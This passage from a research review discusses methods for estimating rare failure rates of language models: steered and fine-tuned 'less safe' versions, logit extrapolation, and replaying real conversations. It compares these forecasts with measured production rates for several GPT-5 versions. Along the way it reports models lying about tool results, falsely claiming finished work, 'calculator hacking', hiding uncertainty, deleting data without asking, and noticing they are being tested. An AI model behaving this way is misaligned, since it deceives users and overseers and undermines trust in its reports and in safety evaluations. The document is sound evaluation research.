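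The calculation assumes that the tested prompts and future prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest that developers draw prompts from past usage or a small trial release, which would make the result an estimate for real traffic. They didn't test what happens when users change what they ask. On ordinary requests, the elicitation probabilities may also be too low to measure by sampling replies.

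### Sampling replies from a less safe version

Angell and colleagues estimate these low probabilities with importance sampling over replies. The evaluator keeps the prompt fixed, draws replies from a version of the model that misbehaves more often, and uses the same weighted estimate as for test prompts. Each reply's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the less safe version. If 300 of 1,000 replies are failures and their average weight is 1/3,000, the original model's failure rate on that prompt is about one in 10,000.

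To make the less safe version, Angell and colleagues record the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples and take the average difference between the two. They add a multiple of this difference to the activations as the model writes, which steers it toward unsafe replies. If they steer too strongly, the replies become unlike anything the original model would write, and the weights vary greatly. To prevent this, they blend in some of the original model's probabilities or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a small set of prompts.

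The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer replies. Angell and colleagues could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 replies, whereas 500 replies from the original model would contain no failures 95% of the time. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, each tested on 20 leading questions. To use it, an evaluator needs the model's parameters and a reliable grader.

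Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, can estimate the rates of much rarer failures. It trains a copy of the model to fail more often, rather than steering the model, and penalizes the copy for departing too far from the original. It adjusts the penalty during training according to the effective sample size. Training requires a signal that guides the copy toward the failure, but not examples of the failure, which may be very hard to collect.

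They tested the method on more than 300 events in two small models, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. In the tests where they could best verify the answer, it was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million, even with training included. After training on GPT-2, 128 replies usually gave an estimate within a factor of 16. The events were simple, such as whether certain tokens appeared in the output, so the results don't show that the method would do as well on deception by a large model.

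A developer that has just trained a failure out of a model already has a less safe version, which is the model before that training. *Logit path extrapolation* blends the two versions' token probabilities in various proportions, measures the failure rate at blends where failures are common, and extends the trend to the safer model. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, develop this idea so that the evaluator has to grade only one batch of replies. They define a family of models in which each token $u$ has a probability of

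$$p_\alpha(u) \propto p_{\text{before}}(u)\left(\frac{p_{\text{before}}(u)}{p_{\text{after}}(u)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the model after safety training, and setting it to 0 gives the model before. Positive values exaggerate the difference between the two. If safety training halved a token's probability, an $\alpha$ of 3 multiplies the token's original probability by eight, before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

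ALE first scans a range of $\alpha$ without grading anything, using how far the replies have moved from the original distribution to guess where failures become common. The evaluator then grades one batch at a suitable point. The token probabilities show how much more likely each failing reply would become with slightly more amplification, and the average of these changes gives the slope $s$ of the logarithm of the failure rate. If the trend is a straight line, the failure rate at a distance $d$ from the batch is

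$$P_{\text{target}} = P_{\text{batch}}\, e^{-s d}.$$

In Reichherzer and colleagues' running example, a developer trains Qwen3-8B to write comparisons of secret passwords that always take the same time. The model fails if it writes a plain equality test, which can leak information through its running time. At an $\alpha$ of 4.5, 124 of 1,024 replies failed. The trained model is 5.5 steps away, so if the slope were 1.7, its failure rate would be 12.1% × $e^{-9.35}$, or about 1 in 95,000. A slope of 1.9 would give a third of that rate, so small errors in the slope matter.

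Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly. ALE estimated rates as low as about one in 100,000 using up to about 1,000 graded replies, while direct measurement can require hundreds of thousands of replies. It needs the full token probabilities of both versions, which outside evaluators can get only for open models.

### Which distribution the answer describes

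Each of these methods estimates a probability under a stated distribution of requests or replies, and none of the tests used the distribution of real traffic.

| Method | What varies | Distribution in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Request | Random tokens, each drawn independently |
| Eshra and colleagues | Request | Prompts built from a second model's vocabulary |
| Jones and colleagues | Request and reply | Prompts or instructions written by a model |
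| Angell and colleagues | Reply | The model's replies to each chosen prompt |
| Yang and colleagues | Reply | The model's replies to a fixed prompt |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Reply | The model's replies to chosen coding tasks |

Eshra and colleagues caution that their probabilities are "controlled reference measures, not ... estimates of deployment prevalence", and they found that the results vary a lot with the choice of second model. Deployment simulation does use real traffic, by replaying conversations with a new model, but Eshra and colleagues note that it can't measure failures too rare to appear in the sampled conversations.

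An evaluator could draw requests from traffic, estimate $f(x)$ for each with a less safe version of the model, and average the results. Angell and colleagues call estimating rates on an "in-the-wild" distribution of ordinary prompts a valuable extension for future work. But even with perfect estimates of $f(x)$, the average can be far too low if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in a million has a 10% chance of causing a failure, and every other request has a chance of one in a billion. The deployment rate is then about 101 failures per billion requests. A sample of 1,000 requests has a 99.9% chance of containing no dangerous requests, in which case the evaluator will report a rate of one per billion.

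Oversampling requests that a classifier flags as dangerous can make rare failures easier to find. If the classifier flags 0.5% of traffic, including every dangerous request, and one flagged request in 5,000 is dangerous, then a random sample of 15,000 flagged requests has a 95% chance of including at least one dangerous request. Generating 30 replies to each sampled request would almost certainly reveal a failure if a dangerous request is present. This takes 450,000 replies, while a uniform sample would need about 30 million for a 95% chance of including one failure. The reduction depends on the classifier being able to recognize the danger from the request alone.

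### Missing some of the ways a model can fail

A less safe version of a model may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model insults its users. The original calls them "buffoon" once in 100,000 replies and "numbskull" once in a million, so its true rate of insults is 11 per million replies. The less safe version says "numbskull" in half of its replies but "buffoon" only once in a million.

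Logit path extrapolation would get this wrong. Blending in more of the less safe version makes "numbskull" common but never makes "buffoon" more common, so nearly all the insults are "numbskull" at every blend where insults are frequent enough to measure. Extrapolating from these blends gives an estimate of one per million, which is too low by a factor of 11, and the error can be present even when the points fit the line perfectly.

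Importance sampling has the same problem, even though its estimates are unbiased. In 1,000 replies from the less safe version, about 500 say "numbskull", each with a weight of 0.000001 / 0.5, or two in a million. The resulting estimate is one per million, with a standard error of only about 3% of that. If "buffoon" comes up, which happens in roughly one run in 1,000, its weight of 10 pushes the estimate to about 1%. The average over all runs is the correct 11 per million, but about 999 runs in 1,000 give an estimate that is far too low, with a narrow confidence interval.

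Yang and colleagues call this *under-coverage*. Evaluators can't detect it from the effective sample size, because they calculate that number from the replies they happened to draw. Blending in the original model, as Angell and colleagues do, makes the weights less extreme, but it doesn't make "buffoon" common enough to find. If half the replies came from the original model, a sample of 1,000 would still have only about a 0.5% chance of including "buffoon".

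One proposed repair is to limit how much the less safe version can raise any token's probability. With a limit of 1,000 times the original, "numbskull" can reach a probability of one in 1,000 and "buffoon" one in 100. Training that version to produce as many insults as possible would favor "buffoon", the insult the original model uses more often. The repair suits importance sampling better than extrapolation, because it's unclear whether failure rates would still follow a straight line under such a limit.

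Reichherzer and colleagues found signs of the problem in code. When models wrote short expressions, failures took a single form, and reweighting was more accurate than extrapolation. When models wrote whole functions, failures took several forms and the amplified model didn't always reproduce them all, so reweighting sometimes produced large errors. Extrapolating from a batch with milder amplification avoided these errors.

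Methods that search by making small changes can also get stuck on one way of failing. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) studies unusual replies from a small story-writing model. Its method repeatedly cuts a reply at some point, has the model rewrite the ending, and favors rewrites with more of a chosen property, in this case being hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it found none of those with probabilities below about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the difficulty of reaching isolated kinds of failure through small changes.

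An evaluator can check for failures that the method misses by collecting examples from other sources, such as user reports, red-teaming or the graded part of a traffic log. The evaluator then runs both versions of the model on each example to compute its weight. A weight above 1 means that the supposedly less safe version is less likely than the original to write that reply. In the example, "buffoon" has a weight of 10, so a single user complaint about it would show that the estimate of one per million can't be trusted.

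## How converted test scores and replayed conversations compare with measured rates

Researchers can check an estimated deployment rate only after a developer releases the model and measures how often it misbehaves in real traffic. Williams and colleagues did this for the "Thinking" versions of four OpenAI models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), which reason before they answer. They compared the measured rates with two kinds of forecast, one converted from the model's test scores and the other made by replaying real conversations using the new model.

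### How the study worked

The researchers sampled about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5.4's deployment and about 200,000 from each of the other three. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and eight are misaligned behaviors, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The last is reasoning text stating that the model is being tested.

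GPT-5 Thinking graded only the last reply in each conversation, with separate instructions for each category. It graded both the simulated replies and the production traffic, so if it wrongly flags some kind of harmless reply, it will do so in both, and a forecast can look accurate even when both rates are too high. The study therefore shows how well each method predicts how often the grader will flag replies, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves.

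The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts and statistical tests in early March 2026, before release. It then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at GPT-5.4's production rates. The main results use the April forecasts, which nobody could have fitted to those rates. However, OpenAI didn't have the April forecasts when it decided to release the model.

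### One discount factor for every score

The simplest conversion divides every test score by the same number, as OpenAI does with its gender-bias score. The table shows the number that would have converted GPT-5.4's test score into its production rate in each category. The test scores are the Challenging Prompts results from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 card, and the production rates come from Williams and colleagues.

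| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in production | Test rate divided by production rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
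| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

The nonzero ratios differ by a factor of 20. GPT-5.4 failed 2.5 times as often on violence as on sexual content in the test, but eight times as often on sexual content as on violence in production. A developer who relied on the test scores would therefore have misidentified the most common problem.

With hindsight, the best single factor for the seven nonzero scores is about 250, the geometric mean of their ratios to the measured rates. Dividing the scores by 250 gives five estimates within a factor of 1.8 of the measured rate, but the estimate for violence is five times too high and the one for sexual content is four times too low. The same calculation gives a factor of about 380 for GPT-5, 510 for GPT-5.1 and 230 for GPT-5.2. A single factor can therefore give a rough estimate of the rate in a typical category,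 but not in every category, and no factor can turn a score of zero into the right rate.

Using a separate conversion factor for each category gives somewhat better estimates. Applying GPT-5.2's ratios to GPT-5.4's seven nonzero scores gives estimates that are all within a factor of 2.7 of the measured rates. But in five of the seven categories, a developer would have come closer by ignoring the test and assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2 had.

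### A fitted line for each category

Williams and colleagues used a more flexible conversion. For each category, they fitted the line

$$\log q = \alpha \log x + \beta,$$

where $x$ is a model's failure rate on the Challenging Prompts and $q$ is its failure rate in production. They fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then entered GPT-5.4's test score to get a forecast. A slope $\alpha$ of 1 would mean that a constant discount factor works. A slope of 0 would mean that the test score makes no difference.

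Fitting two parameters to three data points makes a bad fit very hard to detect. Excluding extremism, the slopes implied by the published rates range from about −1 for sexual content to 0.8 for non-violent wrongdoing. The slope for violent wrongdoing is also negative, at about −0.6. For sexual content and violent wrongdoing, the earlier models that misbehaved more often on the test had lower rates of misbehavior in production.

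The next table compares the converted scores with the measured rates and with two other forecasts, one based on replayed conversations and one that reuses GPT-5.2's production rate. All figures are failures per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Measured for GPT-5.4 | Converted score | Replayed conversations | GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 13.7 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.4 |
| Self-harm | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.1 |
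| Harassment | 63.4 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 56.0 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 12.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 7.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 17.9 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 88.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

The converted scores were within a factor of 1.5 of the measured rates for violence, self-harm, harassment and violent wrongdoing. They were about half the measured rates for hate, sexual content and sexual content involving minors. They were too low by a factor of 16 for non-violent wrongdoing and by a factor of more than 30 for extremism.

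The converted rate for non-violent wrongdoing was off because GPT-5.4 scored zero on the test. Zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added half a failure to the count, which makes the converted rate depend on how many prompts the test contains. They also had to extend the line far below the scores they had fitted it to, which ranged from 7.7% to 16.3%. For extremism, all three earlier models had scored zero as well, so the researchers had almost nothing to fit the line to.

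The error on sexual content came from the line's negative slope. The failure rate on the test rose from 3.9% for GPT-5.2 to 6.7% for GPT-5.4, and the line converted that increase into a predicted fall in the production rate, from 89 to 54 per 100,000. The production rate instead rose to 110, moving in the same direction as the raw test score.

Using a fitted line also means assuming that a given model's score stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 card, reports different Challenging Prompts results from that card for the same older models. GPT-5.1's failure rate on non-violent wrongdoing fell from 16.3% to 1.0%, and GPT-5.2's failure rate on hate rose from 2.1% to 7.3%. OpenAI says that it tests the latest version of each model and that results vary somewhat.

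These revisions can reverse a prediction. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5.2 in production on both hate and sexual content involving minors. In both categories, its test scores were also worse than GPT-5.2's in the March card but better in the April card. The April card also lists a 13.2% failure rate for GPT-5.5 on hate. OpenAI traced this to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow, so the grader was counting acceptable replies as failures.

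### Replaying real conversations

The rival method, *deployment simulation*, avoids conversion altogether. It has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and drops the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setup as close to the real product as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody is tracking yet.
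4. Graders with fixed instructions count the failures in each category, and the share of replies that fail is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders measure real traffic, so that the developer can score the forecast.

The sample contains each kind of context in its natural proportion, so the forecast needs no weights. The forecast can still be wrong if users change what they ask, if the replay differs from the product, or if the sample contains too few failures. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages.

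Replay usually predicted correctly whether a failure would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues examined 27 changes, covering nine disallowed-content categories across three releases. In the 13 cases where the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right 12 times and the Challenging Prompts 7 times, about what chance would give. Over all 27 changes, replay was right 20 times and the Challenging Prompts 16.

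Replayed conversations and converted test scores disagreed on five of the 13 large changes, and replay was right every time. Three of the five were changes in extremism, where every model had scored zero on the test and the tie counted as a wrong answer. Without extremism, replay was right on 9 of 10 changes and converted scores on 7 of 10, which is a much weaker case for replay. Some penalty for the ties is still fair, though, because the test couldn't register those changes at all.

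For the size of the rates, a useful measure is the *multiplicative error*, the factor by which a forecast is too high or too low. Across the nine categories in the table, the median error is about 1.5 for replay and 1.9 for the converted scores. The registered test used a different measure, which takes account of the number of failures. If a forecast is $p$ and the measured share of failures is $\theta$, the loss is

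$$L = -\big[\theta \ln p + (1-\theta)\ln(1-p)\big].$$

A lower loss is better. When forecasts are off by the same factor, the penalty is proportional to how often the failure occurs. A forecast of half the true rate receives a penalty 100 times as large when the failure occurs in 300 replies per 100,000 as when it occurs in 3.

Replay had the lower loss in six of the nine categories and on average. To see whether chance could explain this, the researchers recalculated the average difference in loss for all 512 ways of making each of the nine differences positive or negative. The average favored replay at least as strongly as the observed average in 24 of the 512, which gives a p-value of 24/512, or 0.047.

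This result is weak evidence. Williams and colleagues say it shouldn't count as confirmatory because they corrected an error in the converted scores after seeing the outcomes. Nearly all the advantage also came from non-violent wrongdoing, extremism and sexual content, where the conversion had failed because of zero scores or a negative slope. On the other six categories, the two methods performed almost equally well.

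The audit step has had less testing. Williams and colleagues audited GPT-5.4's production traffic and found no new kind of misalignment. In 700,000 conversations, a behavior that occurs in about 0.003% of replies should appear about 20 times, and fewer than ten times in only about one of every 200 such samples. The audit's result therefore suggests that no new behavior was that common. This assumes that the audit always notices a behavior that appears at least ten times.

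### The previous release's rate as a forecast

The main registered hypothesis was that replay would beat the assumption that nothing changes. It didn't. Replay had the lower loss in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). Williams and colleagues report the comparison at three stages:

| Forecasts | Against the previous release's rate | Against converted scores |
|---|---|---|
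| March, before release | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | Better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| April, before seeing outcomes | Better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | Better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | Better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

Both corrections made replay look worse. The first fixed the error that had weakened the converted scores. The second changed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts from a mistyped 74 per 100,000 to 267.7. The team deserves credit for publishing the history of corrections, because the p-value of 0.006 would have been impressive.

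Three of the 20 categories mostly decided the comparison with the previous release's rate:

| Failures per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2's rate | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The rate of lying about tools tripled, and replay predicted the increase almost exactly. A developer would very much want to know about such an increase before release, and the previous rate could not have predicted it. But replay also predicted large falls in fabricated facts and calculator hacking (using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search). Both became more common, and the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low. If the researchers had excluded only fabricated facts, replay would have had a lower average loss than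 the previous rate.

Across all 20 categories, the median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both replay and the forecast that used the previous rate. Replay was within a factor of two of the measured rate in 15 categories, compared with 13 for the previous rate. But replay's largest error was a factor of 21, while the previous rate's was about 5.

Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between replay forecasts and measured rates across three releases. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that gets this broad pattern right will have a high correlation. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses the previous release's rates.

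Replay was more accurate than the previous rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. But the 11 categories were selected because their rates changed, so using the previous rate as a forecast is certain to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each of them. Before release, a developer doesn't know which categories will change that much.

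A developer that has the previous model's measured rate could use both forecasts. If the replay software has a constant bias, it should distort the old model's simulated rate as much as the new one's, so dividing one by the other removes it:

$$\text{forecast} = \text{old model's measured rate} \times \frac{\text{new model's simulated rate}}{\text{old model's simulated rate}}.$$

For harassment, GPT-5.2's measured rate was 56.0 per 100,000, but its simulated rate was only 37.6. For GPT-5.4, the plain replay forecast is 36.5 and the adjusted forecast is 54.4, which is much closer to the measured 63.4. Over the nine disallowed-content categories, the median error is about 1.25 for the adjusted forecast, 1.4 for the previous rate and 1.5 for plain replay. This calculation was done after the fact on a few categories, so it needs testing on another release. OpenAI's later *GPT-5.6 System Card*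 (2026) takes a similar approach, comparing the new model's simulated rates with the old model's for the same reason.

The forecasts OpenAI published at release were less accurate. For the eleven kinds of disallowed content, the GPT-5.4 card's forecasts had a median error of about 1.9, against 1.6 for the April versions. Measured rates were higher than the card's forecasts in 10 of the 11 categories, although OpenAI wrote that it expected them to be lower because the product has safeguards besides the model's own training. Some of the gap may come from changes in measurement, since the card and the later paper give different rates even for GPT-5.2 (about 60 and 89 per 100,000 for sexual content).

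### Errors from the replay and errors from changed traffic

A replay forecast can miss because the replay differs from the product or because the new model's users send different requests. Williams and colleagues separated these causes with the GPT-5.4 replays described earlier. Write $r(5.4 \to 5.2)$ for its failure rate on GPT-5.2's conversations, $r(5.4 \to 5.4)$ for its rate on its own, and $r(5.4)$ for its rate in production. Then

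$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the error from the replay environment, because both of its rates use the same model and traffic. The second is the error from the change in traffic. These errors can partly cancel. If the replay halves the rate and the older traffic raises it by half, the forecast is only a quarter too low.

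The replay environment caused most of the largest errors. Changes in traffic altered no rate by more than a factor of about 2.5, so they can explain only a small part of the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. The environment accounts for the remaining factor of at least eight. This is fairly good news for the method, because a developer can fix its replay software but can't control what users ask.

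In an online discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues, one reply suggests that tool errors and other surprises make models suspect a test, and that this is why they voice such suspicions less often in replays without simulated tools than in production. If so, those replays probably contain too few tool failures and would understate any misbehavior that tool failures trigger.

The GPT-5.6 card repeats the check on the environment with newer software. When GPT-5.5 answered its own production conversations again, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior.

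Chance alone produces errors of this size when failures are rare. With $k_1$ failures in production and $k_2$ in the replay, OpenAI uses an approximation under which a perfect replay would still be off by a factor of up to

$$\exp\!\left(1.645\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{k_1}+\tfrac{1}{k_2}}\right)$$

about 90% of the time. That is a factor of 2.1 with ten failures in each sample, and 1.26 with a hundred in each. By this standard, chance could explain most of the errors on disallowed content, but not several of those on misaligned behavior.

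OpenAI couldn't score its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software so much that the forecasts were no longer comparable to the later production rates. A developer that keeps improving its method will keep having this problem unless it saves the old version and runs it once more after release.

### Forecasts for coding agents

Replayed coding sessions that used the simulated tools described earlier looked real to a GPT-5.4 judge and had misalignment rates similar to those of real sessions. The researchers had tuned the simulator and the judge against each other over eight rounds, so the judge was not easy to fool.

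OpenAI has used the method on three later models. It predicted slightly more misaligned behavior for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, nearly all of it minor, and put the rate of serious cases at 0.01% for both models. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted an increase in serious cases, meaning actions that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When OpenAI monitored its own staff's real use of the model, it found increases of similar size.

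This is the best evidence so far that replay can predict how an agent's behavior will change, but the test was easier than a true forecast. Some of the replayed sessions came from staff using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 itself, so they were likely to be more similar to the traffic being predicted. The replays were also easier to recognize as simulated than in the earlier experiment. The judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, mistook the simulated session for the real one 42% of the time, compared with 49.5% before, possibly because Sol is a better judge.

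For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as for GPT-5.6 Sol. All these results come from use by OpenAI staff, and OpenAI warns that they don't directly measure safety for outside users.

### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside researchers can't replay a company's private logs, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public dataset. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average multiplicative error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent production conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate in a category 64% of the time, modestly better than chance.

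An estimate with an error of 2.44 would be poor for OpenAI, which can look up the previous model's rate. It is much more useful to an outsider, who has no production rates and would otherwise have to guess whether a failure occurs once in 1,000 replies or once in 100,000.

Sheahan and Carroll extended the test to five models by adding o3 and GPT-5. About 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. To check whether the forecasts reflected real differences between models, they ranked the five models in each category by WildChat rate and by production rate. The average rank correlation was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking also appeared in the replayed WildChat conversations at about its production rate, although the models that wrote the original replies did not show this behavior.

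The forecasts were much worse for six categories related to agents and tools, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as elsewhere. That ratio must depend heavily on how they averaged, because the average error over all eight misaligned behaviors, including these six, was only 3.6. The six were also significantly harder to predict on a second measure, which allows for chance at low rates. One would expect this weakness because WildChat has very little agentic work.

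Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. In the study of five models, hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error on misaligned behaviors only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader can often spot an invented tool result from the reply alone, but it may need the reasoning to detect uncertainty that the reply leaves out.

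### Agreement with Petri

To compare companies, Sheahan and Carroll also had 15 models from four companies each answer 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 Thinking judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a list of categories. They compared the resulting ranking with scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, in which one model invents scenarios and plays out long conversations designed to draw out serious misbehavior. Among the 11 models with both scores, the rank correlation was 0.973, and both methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

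This is surprising because Petri's conversations are synthetic and adversarial, while WildChat's are real, mostly short and often trivial. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency toward safe behavior that also governs what a model does in high-stakes situations, in which case WildChat is an easy way to gauge serious risks. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common failures, such as giving in too easily or making things up, rather than the rare and serious ones it is designed to find. In that case, neither overall score would be much use for gauging serious risks.

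Both methods show newer models doing better, which could also explain much of their agreement. Two measures that shared only this trend would still rank the models similarly. Comparing models released at about the same time would help separate the trend from real agreement. The judge is an OpenAI model, so it may also favor replies that follow OpenAI's policies. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

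### What a ranking can and can't replace

A test that ranks models correctly is useful even if its failure rates are far from those in deployment. A developer choosing between two versions of a model only needs to know which is safer, and a sudden fall in the ranking is a good reason to investigate before release. But a ranking doesn't show whether the safer version is safe enough. If the developer can accept 50 failures per 100,000 replies, both versions could be above that limit, or both below it.

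A test that ranks two models correctly can still misstate the size of the improvement. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures on the Challenging Prompts for hate fell from 15.9% to 2.1%, a factor of more than seven, while the production rate only halved. For sexual content involving minors, test failures fell by a factor of nearly ten, and the production rate fell by a factor of 1.3.

The rankings are least reliable for comparing successive versions of one model, which is the comparison developers make most often. In every category but one, the Challenging Prompts either contradicted the production order of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 or gave all three the same score. The exception was sexual content involving minors, where two of the models still tied on the test. For sexual content and violent wrongdoing, the test exactly reversed the production order. The 11 models in the Petri comparison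 came from several companies and a longer period, so the differences between them were probably larger and easier to detect.

If test scores reliably ranked models by deployment rate, a developer with measured rates for several older models could use them to bracket a new model's rate. A new model that scored between two older ones would also have a deployment rate between theirs. This method would have failed for GPT-5.4 in the hate category. Its test score of 5.7% was between GPT-5.2's 2.1% and GPT-5's 11.7%, but its deployment rate of 39.0 per 100,000 was more than twice the rate of either.
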